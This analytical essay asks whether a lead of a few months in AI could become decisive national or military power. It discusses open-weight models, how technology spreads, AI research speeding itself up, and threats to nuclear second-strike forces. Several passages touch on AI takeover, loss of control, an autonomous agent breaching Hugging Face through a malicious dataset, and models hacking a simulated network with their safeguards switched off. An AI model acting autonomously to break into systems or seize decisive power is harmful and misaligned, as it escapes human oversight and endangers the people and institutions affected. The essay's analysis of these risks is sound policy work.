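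Skilled people are harder to compare. TIME, citing an analysis of authors at the leading AI conference NeurIPS, reports that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, and that the share of top researchers working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. The consultancy BCG (2026) still credits the American lead in AI partly to talent. Both can be right, because many researchers from China work in the United States. Top researchers matter most for building the next model. To use an existing model well, a state needs many more engineers, analysts and officers who can adapt it to a task and notice when it is wrong.

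China's advantage is clearest in manufacturing, where it accounts for more than a quarter of world output. If the same model gives China and the United States the same drone design on the same day, the country with more factories suited to building it will have more drones a year later. But China's factories depend on imported parts, and Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

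A shared model therefore narrows some gaps between states and widens others. It helps a state most when it replaces something the state lacks, as when a country with few security experts uses GLM-5.3 to find flaws in its software. It favours the stronger state when using it takes resources that state already has in quantity, such as the factories needed to turn a better drone design into drones.

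### Why the same tool spreads at different speeds

In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns. The German army massed its tanks in divisions that communicated by radio and worked closely with aircraft, whereas the French spread many of theirs among the infantry. France asked for an armistice within six weeks. An army can therefore win a campaign outright without better technology, which is some evidence against the claim that only a lead in AI models could be decisive.

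In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies did more to turn them into a striking force, and most navies never acquired a comparable fleet. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA and ETA, did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

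Open weights greatly reduce the money an army needs to acquire AI, but they barely reduce the reorganisation needed to use it well. If Horowitz's theory is right, we should expect most armies to acquire AI but only some to reorganise around it. Today's strongest army might not be one of those that reorganise, because an organisation that has succeeded with its old methods has more reason to keep them.

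Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through the most industries gains the most from them. Spreading them takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Many other accounts of great-power competition assume that a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking its profits. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and standardised production across its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which put computers to use more widely.

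China's policy seems closer to Ding's advice. American companies tend to stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). It is harder to tell whether the strategy is working. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. This might be a sign of slow adoption, but revenue is a poor measure of use in China because its developers give away many of their best models.

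In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. Writing with Bommasani in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials.

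Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as changeable. They ask how trials could become faster, for instance through computer simulation, and which institutions need reform. If they are right, two states with the same model could come to differ greatly in power because only one of them changes its rules.

However, many leaders of AI companies predict that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out, because a machine tool could not redesign the factory around it or train its own operators. An AI that could do both might spread much faster than electricity did. Construction and legislation would still take time, so I expect the diffusion argument to hold better for economies and conventional armies than for cyber operations, which take place entirely on computers.

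### How AI capability becomes national power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The owner would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than by other means. Sometimes AGI might not convert to dominance at all.

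CNAS sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

Each of these mechanisms can increase or reduce a state's power, and the effect could differ greatly between two states with the same model. Growth and military strength depend on the chips, factories and organisations already described. Influence over information depends partly on who owns the platforms. If two governments use the same model to write propaganda, the one that controls a popular video app can put its version in front of more people.

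States using the same model also share its flaws, including any that could lead to loss of control. A state that gives its copies more authority, or checks them less, is more likely to suffer from those flaws, so in this respect the more enthusiastic adopter could be worse off. Political effects also vary by country. The same wave of layoffs might cause little unrest in a state with generous unemployment benefits but bring down the government in another. CNAS recommends programmes to soften the effects of such job losses.

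CNAS describes its method as "informed speculation", and its five mechanisms are more useful as a checklist than as evidence about what will happen. The checklist shows how much the power a state gains from AI depends on things other than the model. CNAS also distinguishes a phase in which only one of two rival states has AGI from a phase in which both do, and expects the rivalry to continue in the second.

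### What nobody can take back

The strongest argument that states with the same model have the same power is that users who download a model's weights no longer depend on its supplier. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the log the agent left, which contained more than 17,000 events.

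Hugging Face first tried leading closed American models (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

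No government had withdrawn a model in this case, and the filters were working as intended. But the same independence would protect a user if a government ordered a company to cut off their access. Neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. For a country with no AI developers of its own, that assurance may be worth more than a somewhat better closed model.

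This independence has limits. Hugging Face owned suitable machines, but a state that must import its chips can lose its supply of new ones. Downloaded models also become outdated, and a state that relies on them depends on foreign developers for the next version.

### Releasing a model to deny a rival its lead

A follower can also use open release against a leader. Suppose an American company develops a new capability in January and a Chinese company matches it in May. If the Chinese company keeps its model closed, customers in other countries can choose between two suppliers. If it publishes the weights, every government with enough chips permanently has the capability. The American company can no longer charge a monopoly price for it, and the US government can no longer offer access in return for concessions.

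Lower prices may also leave the leader with less money to train its next model. How much this would weaken its lead depends on the strength of economic feedback, in which revenue from one model pays for the next. Moonshot and Z.ai have ordinary commercial reasons to publish their models, such as winning users who would not trust a Chinese company with their data, but publishing affects American companies in the same way whatever the motive.

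Open release does much more to deny the leader power over third countries than to equalise the two strongest powers. A follower can publish only what it has built, so the leader keeps any capabilities beyond that, including its unreleased models. The leader's engineers can also study the follower's published weights while keeping their own secret.

The United States has six or seven times as much computing power as China, so it could run more copies of a Chinese open model than China can. But it already has better models of its own, so it gains less from this than the ratio suggests. The Chinese model is most useful where American models are too expensive or refuse to help, as they did at Hugging Face.

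Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more work on defences that do not depend on keeping them scarce. Washington has not settled how to regulate Chinese open models, according to a September overview from CNAS (2026). A ban would stop American companies from using GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, but attackers with a copy of the model could still run it.

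## Can a lead of a few months grow instead of closing?

A lead in capability can grow even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader makes more progress each month, so a follower six months behind has more to make up. The lead does not grow if the follower speeds up just as much at the same time. In 2026 Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. That could double a gap in capability, but the main arguments for a decisive lead depend on progress becoming at least ten times faster.

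### From months to capability

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability a time *L* after the leader. The gap between them is then everything the leader has added during the last *L*:

gap at time *t* = ∫ *r*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − *L* to *s* = *t*

Here *r* is the leader's rate of progress. When the rate is steady, the gap is the rate multiplied by the lag.

An "ordinary year" is the progress a leading developer makes in one year at the ordinary pace. At that pace, a six-month lag is a gap of half an ordinary year. At ten times that pace, the same lag is a gap of five ordinary years, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026.

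If the follower also becomes ten times faster, it covers the original six months of progress in 18 days, so its lag in time shrinks but the gap in capability stays the same.

Other outcomes are possible, depending on when and how much the follower speeds up. In each row below, the leader starts six months ahead and then works ten times faster for a year.

| What the follower does | Gap after one year, in ordinary years | Lag after one year |
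|---|---|---|
| Stays at ordinary speed | 9.5 | 11 months |
| Speeds up tenfold, six months after the leader | 5 | 6 months |
| Speeds up ninefold at once | 1.5 | just under 2 months |
| Speeds up tenfold at once | 0.5 | 18 days |

If each developer's speed depends on its own best model, a follower six months behind gets each boost six months after the leader. The lag then stays at six months while the capability gap grows tenfold, so tracking only the lag would miss the change. If speed instead depends on tools and published ideas that everyone shares, both accelerate together and the capability gap stays the same.

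### Kokotajlo's argument from history

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that a single AI project could take over the world, if it chose to, at 30% or more, even with gradual AI progress. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who expect gradual progress, often citing Christiano, think it rules out a decisive strategic advantage because many projects would advance together and rivals could unite against a frontrunner.

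In chess ratings, a player with 400 points more than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo applies this scale to military history and claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have stood at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His examples include Germany in 1939 against everyone in 1910, and the best fleets of 1850, which were obsolete by 1860. A state 30 years ahead of its rivals could therefore have conquered them all. If progress runs 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, or about four months if it runs 100 times faster.

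He then models how such a lead could arise. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ideas, but only the leader can use the ideas it hoards, so its lead over the second-best project grows even if it discovers fewer ideas than the rest of the world combined.

Leaks and spies would spread some of the technology a leader keeps secret, but Kokotajlo expects this to happen at roughly today's pace, because people and institutions would change less than the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading, but Kokotajlo thinks secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from a single AI project.

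One weakness in the historical comparison is that Germany's forces in 1939 depended on fuel and other supplies that the world of 1910 could not have provided in the same quantities, so part of their strength came from everyone else having advanced too. Kokotajlo's arithmetic is also wrong. In his illustrative scenario, the leader's advantage falls to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals five to 50 years, and it reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

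Kokotajlo answers the objection that a coalition could outpace the leader by arguing that AI research is harder to pool than trade, because it depends on gifted people talking face to face. He also argues that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. With this second reply he concedes much of the objection, since rule by a broad coalition of states would be very different from rule by one state or company.

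### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

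Real projects also use public research, which Kokotajlo likens to a strong wind pushing both cars. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries available to everyone, its advantage in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically, much as it does for the ninefold follower in the table. He concludes that a project producing only a small share of general progress would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead, almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

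A commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". The commenter is probably right, because an army fights with the weapons it has. The date its enemy will get the same weapons matters only if the war lasts that long. The power to dominate therefore depends on whether the gap in capability grows, and a speedup that both sides share barely widens that gap.

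A decisive lead is still possible after this correction. Kokotajlo thinks one company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of an acceleration lasting several years. He also still expects leaks to speed up less than research does. Christiano, whom he quotes, agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerates, but he had doubts about smaller entities such as companies.

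Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive depends on the same question. He makes it conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers compress about a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At that speed, three months would bring about two and a half years of ordinary progress, a gain the follower would lack only if it had not automated its research as well.

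Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger view held by other adherents of the dominance doctrine, that once AI automates AI research, any gap can only grow, and ever faster. They cite an Anthropic pitch deck predicting that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". There is little sign of that yet, since an open-weight model was only three months behind in December 2026, but those later cycles have barely begun.

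### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

A lead could widen through recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses the term only for research with no human involvement. Developers have not reached that point. AI agents now write code and run experiments, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

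In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He gave this as one of two reasons for slowing down. His company sells AI and benefits from a reputation for rapid progress, but he was also calling for limits on his own business.

His company had published some of its evidence in June. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude had written more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually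 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI help was very unlikely to be as valuable as having every employee do everything four times faster.

Anthropic repeats a test that avoids the problem of self-reports. It gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But much of AI research has neither the fixed goal nor the automatic score of this task.

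The best evidence on overall progress comes from an outside evaluation by METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

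Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The scores also come from well-specified tasks, so progress on open-ended work may be slower.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a document published in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed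 the company's early-warning threshold.

Doubling the rate of overall AI progress implies a much larger change in research itself. Cotra (2026) calculates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through larger training runs and better software. If software normally supplies a share *s* of the growth and training compute grows at its usual rate, software progress must speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/*s* to double the overall rate. That factor is 3 if *s* is a half and 2.5 if *s* is two-thirds.

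Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays the same, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up. She uses a software speed-up of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, and this requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises the labour estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

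### Whether followers speed up too

A lead grows only if the leader accelerates more than its followers. METR found an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The difference could mean Anthropic was pulling away, but METR also gives two explanations based on measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

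The gap between released closed and open-weight models has widened little so far. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap had grown only from about 7 points to 8 by early 2026. If the leaders had doubled their pace while the lag in time stayed the same, the gap in points would have doubled too. But these figures end in May and cover only publicly available models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when counting its unreleased models. With the public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

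A lead could therefore grow inside a company before outsiders can measure it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely this was.

Followers have their own models for research. An open-weight model that matches a closed one from four months ago can write code and run experiments about as well as the closed one did then. The lag in time would therefore stay steady while the gap in capability grew, as with the follower in the table who speeds up six months after the leader.

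Automating research could also widen the lead of a developer with more chips, even if its rival starts with the same model. Suppose two developers have equally good researchers and identical models, but one has a seventh of the other's chips, roughly the ratio between China and the United States. While people do all the research, Cotra's formula gives the developer with fewer chips √(1/7), or 38%, of the other's speed. Once AI does the research, the supply of labour also depends on chips, so that figure falls to √(1/7 × 1/7), or 14%.

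This calculation covers only discovery, but followers can also copy the leader's methods. Hiding those methods makes copying harder, and Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" as research accelerated. Anthropic's redactions fit that prediction, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have been releasing models more often than before. Investors and customers reward frequent releases, and each release gives followers another model to study.

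Each release also gives followers a new model to distil. If the leader releases one every two months, followers can always learn from a fairly recent model. But if the leader works at ten times the ordinary speed and keeps its best model private for a year, then by the end of that year followers are learning from a model that is ten years out of date at the ordinary pace of progress. The leader would lose a year of revenue from its best model unless its government or investors replaced the money.

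A follower could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model weights. Kokotajlo's example understates how much this would help. Soviet spies could steal the design of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build factories to make the plutonium, whereas stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto enough chips. The stolen model could also do research, which would give the thief much of the leader's research speed-up.

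But stolen weights lose their value faster when progress is faster. If progress is ten times its ordinary speed, a copy taken three months ago is as outdated as a copy two and a half years old would ordinarily be. A thief with enough chips could use the copy to keep up with the leader, but one without them would have to keep stealing newer weights.

### How far the feedback could go

If AI doubles the speed of research, a six-month lag equals a year of progress at the earlier rate. Whether AI can make research ten times faster depends first on the parts it does not speed up. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

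Choosing what to study may be another. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public cannot judge how strong that finding is, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

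Diminishing returns could stop a lead from compounding. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines this using a ratio usually called *r*, the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above one, the added researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates even if the hardware stays the same.

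In the simplest version of such a model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 11% less time if *r* is 1.2, but almost three times as long if *r* is 0.4, in which case the acceleration soon ends. Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above one, though they treat limited compute for experiments as a major obstacle.

The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Writing in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later finding of a doubling does not refute him, because AI can give research a one-time speedup by taking over more of the work even if *r* is below one. The wide gap between two analyses of much the same question suggests that nobody has measured the feedback well.

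*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the probability of different outcomes by simulating many combinations of three uncertain values. It assumes that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress two to 32 times faster, that *r* would start between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. In about 60% of the simulations, software improvements alone compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and in about 20% they compress more than ten years into less than one. One author later conceded that the uncertainty about the limits was "way bigger" than the simulation allowed, which makes very large accelerations more likely than these results suggest.

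Counting unreleased models, the leading developers may be 7 to 13 months ahead of the public frontier. If their AI progress ran at three times the ordinary speed and followers did not speed up too, that lead would equal about two to three years of ordinary progress. At ten times, it would equal about six to eleven. Both are well short of Kokotajlo's 30 years, which also included progress in ships, aircraft and industry. Faster AI research would not automatically speed those up by the same factor, and an actor ten years ahead in AI software would still have to turn it into weapons.

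## Could a lead in AI become military dominance?

A lead in AI could help its holder win wars against many states, but it would not give dominance over a nuclear-armed rival that could still retaliate. Most proposed ways to prevent retaliation need satellites, interceptors or submarines that take years to build, and the rival would notice them being built. Cyberattacks need far less hardware, and a test in December 2026 showed that one new generation of models can consistently succeed where the previous one consistently failed.

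Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of an AI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and most authors accept this test. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examine whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI in their *Foreign Affairs* essay "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" and in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They argue that between nuclear powers, the side that cares more about a dispute and will run the greater risk tends to prevail, even if it is weaker. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington cannot force Moscow to give way on matters Moscow considers vital.

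A leader would therefore have to defeat its rival's second-strike capability. Lalwani gives three ways: destroy every weapon before it can fire, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. She and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will make any of them reliable unless AI advances very fast. Pimpale (2026) is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike so far, and that a large AI lead could remove that obstacle by the mid-2030s.

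### Silos

The locations of missile silos are known, so their missiles depend on thick concrete, large numbers and fast launches to survive an attack. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance now. The table applies those figures to 200 silos, assuming that each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

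| Warheads aimed at each silo | Silos left at 1985 accuracy | Silos left at current accuracy | Chance that none is left at current accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 | almost zero |
| 2 | 166 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 4 | 137 | 0.02 | 98% |

Better navigation and guidance made missile silos vulnerable without any lead in AI. The defender can respond by building more silos. Satellite images from 2021 showed China building about 330 new ones. Aiming three warheads at each would take about 990, nearly two-thirds of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. The defender can also fire its missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads land.

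### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them first. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine clues that human analysts would miss, such as faint sounds in sonar recordings, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull and surface wakes in satellite images. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

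Even with better software, a navy would face a trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) counts this trade-off among the basic limits on detection. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into 100,000 cells, ten of which contain a submarine. A detector that recognises 99% of submarines and wrongly flags 1% of empty cells would report about 1,000 false contacts along with the ten real ones. An AI that cut false alarms by a factor of a hundred would make the search practical. But the defender could cheaply create more of them, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

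Researchers disagree about which sensors could detect submarines. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar and laser satellites. Radar can detect wakes in certain conditions, and lasers could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviews the proposed technologies and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for submarines, can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

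New sensors may help the defender more than the attacker. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in waters close to home, where their own aircraft, ships and mines can protect them. Stefanick argues that a state can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than off a distant enemy's. Graham and Singer describe a network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific. The network could endanger American submarines that enter the area, but American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of other ocean to hide in.

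This geography makes an American lead more threatening to China and Russia than a Chinese lead would be to the United States. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect, and they leave port near the territory of American allies. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking them but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike. In a published exchange, *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press offer no valid technical basis for thinking that American submarines are becoming vulnerable too.

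A navy that found every submarine would still have to sink them all at about the same time. If six were at sea and the navy had a 95% chance of sinking each one, it would have a 74% chance of sinking all six. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. The ships for such an attack are also scarce. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

### Mobile launchers

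Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

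Recognising a missile launcher is not enough to destroy it if it can drive away. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 310 square kilometres ten minutes after a satellite last saw it. After 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile from the United States to China, the area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Having to stay on roads reduces the area to search, but doubling the truck's speed quadruples it.

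AI could reduce the delay between taking a picture and firing, but the missile would still need time to arrive. Pimpale suggests firing from submarines on a low trajectory. A missile fired this way would cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, but parts of western China are farther than that from any sea. Continuous tracking would work better, if the attacker could update the missile's target in flight and the satellites survived.

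Defenders have many simple countermeasures. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on decoy trucks, netting over roads and attacks on satellites. Netting and decoys don't require good AI, so a follower could adopt them without catching up in AI. Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may even favour deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine".

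Mobile missile launchers seem to be the part of an arsenal most vulnerable to a rival with a lead in AI. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but Lieber and Press point out that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved greatly since then. A state that relied mainly on mobile launchers would have more to fear than one with missile submarines.

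### Command networks

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire from reaching the rest. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some states also have bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI would not help much in attacking them. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems. It might disrupt orders for long enough for the attacker to find more submarines and launchers.

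Such an attack would probably require lasting access to the rival's networks, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. For the same reason, the attacker could not rehearse on the real networks and would have to practise on a simulation. The simulation's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about some of the world's most secret systems. Pimpale is concerned about deterrence but thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely. He expects AI to confuse or delay them instead.

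Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may order the commander to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

### The cyber test of December 2026

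AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a small lead can matter in a cyberattack. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network AISI has built. Unlike AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth attempt, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

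*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in compute. AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). But the conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

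OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to Mathrubhumi. The Decoder reports that AISI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol by July, when the model nearly completed The Last Ones. On Zero Energy, then, a few months separated a model that always failed from models that succeeded in every completed run. This is strong evidence that a small lead can bring more than a small advantage.

On other tests, the difference between the same two generations was smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. On another set of tests, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

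When an attack has many steps, gradual improvement in a model can produce a sudden jump in its success rate. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, all of which must work on the first attempt. A model that completes each step 85% of the time will finish the attack less than 1% of the time. A successor that completes each step 99% of the time will finish it 74% of the time. Real models can retry failed steps, but the same effect probably explains some of the difference between Irregular's results and AISI's.

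A disarming strike would need more reliability than 12 successes in 12 attempts can establish. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. At that rate, an attacker that had to break into ten such networks at once would succeed about 8% of the time. Nuclear command networks would also have defenders, who could use their own AI to look for flaws, even if it was some months older than the attacker's. AISI did not test how much this would help.

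It is also unclear how long OpenAI's advantage over public models will last. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as they did in AISI's July tests, they should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warned in July that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps in cyber capability. A government with early access could use the months before they catch up to break into foreign networks and set up hidden access that could remain afterward. This would help it considerably with espionage and sabotage, but it would not disarm a nuclear power.

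### Missile defence

Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived the first strike. A defender may need to track hundreds of missiles, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them all in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Israel's Iron Dome has a much easier task, since it protects a small area from small rockets.

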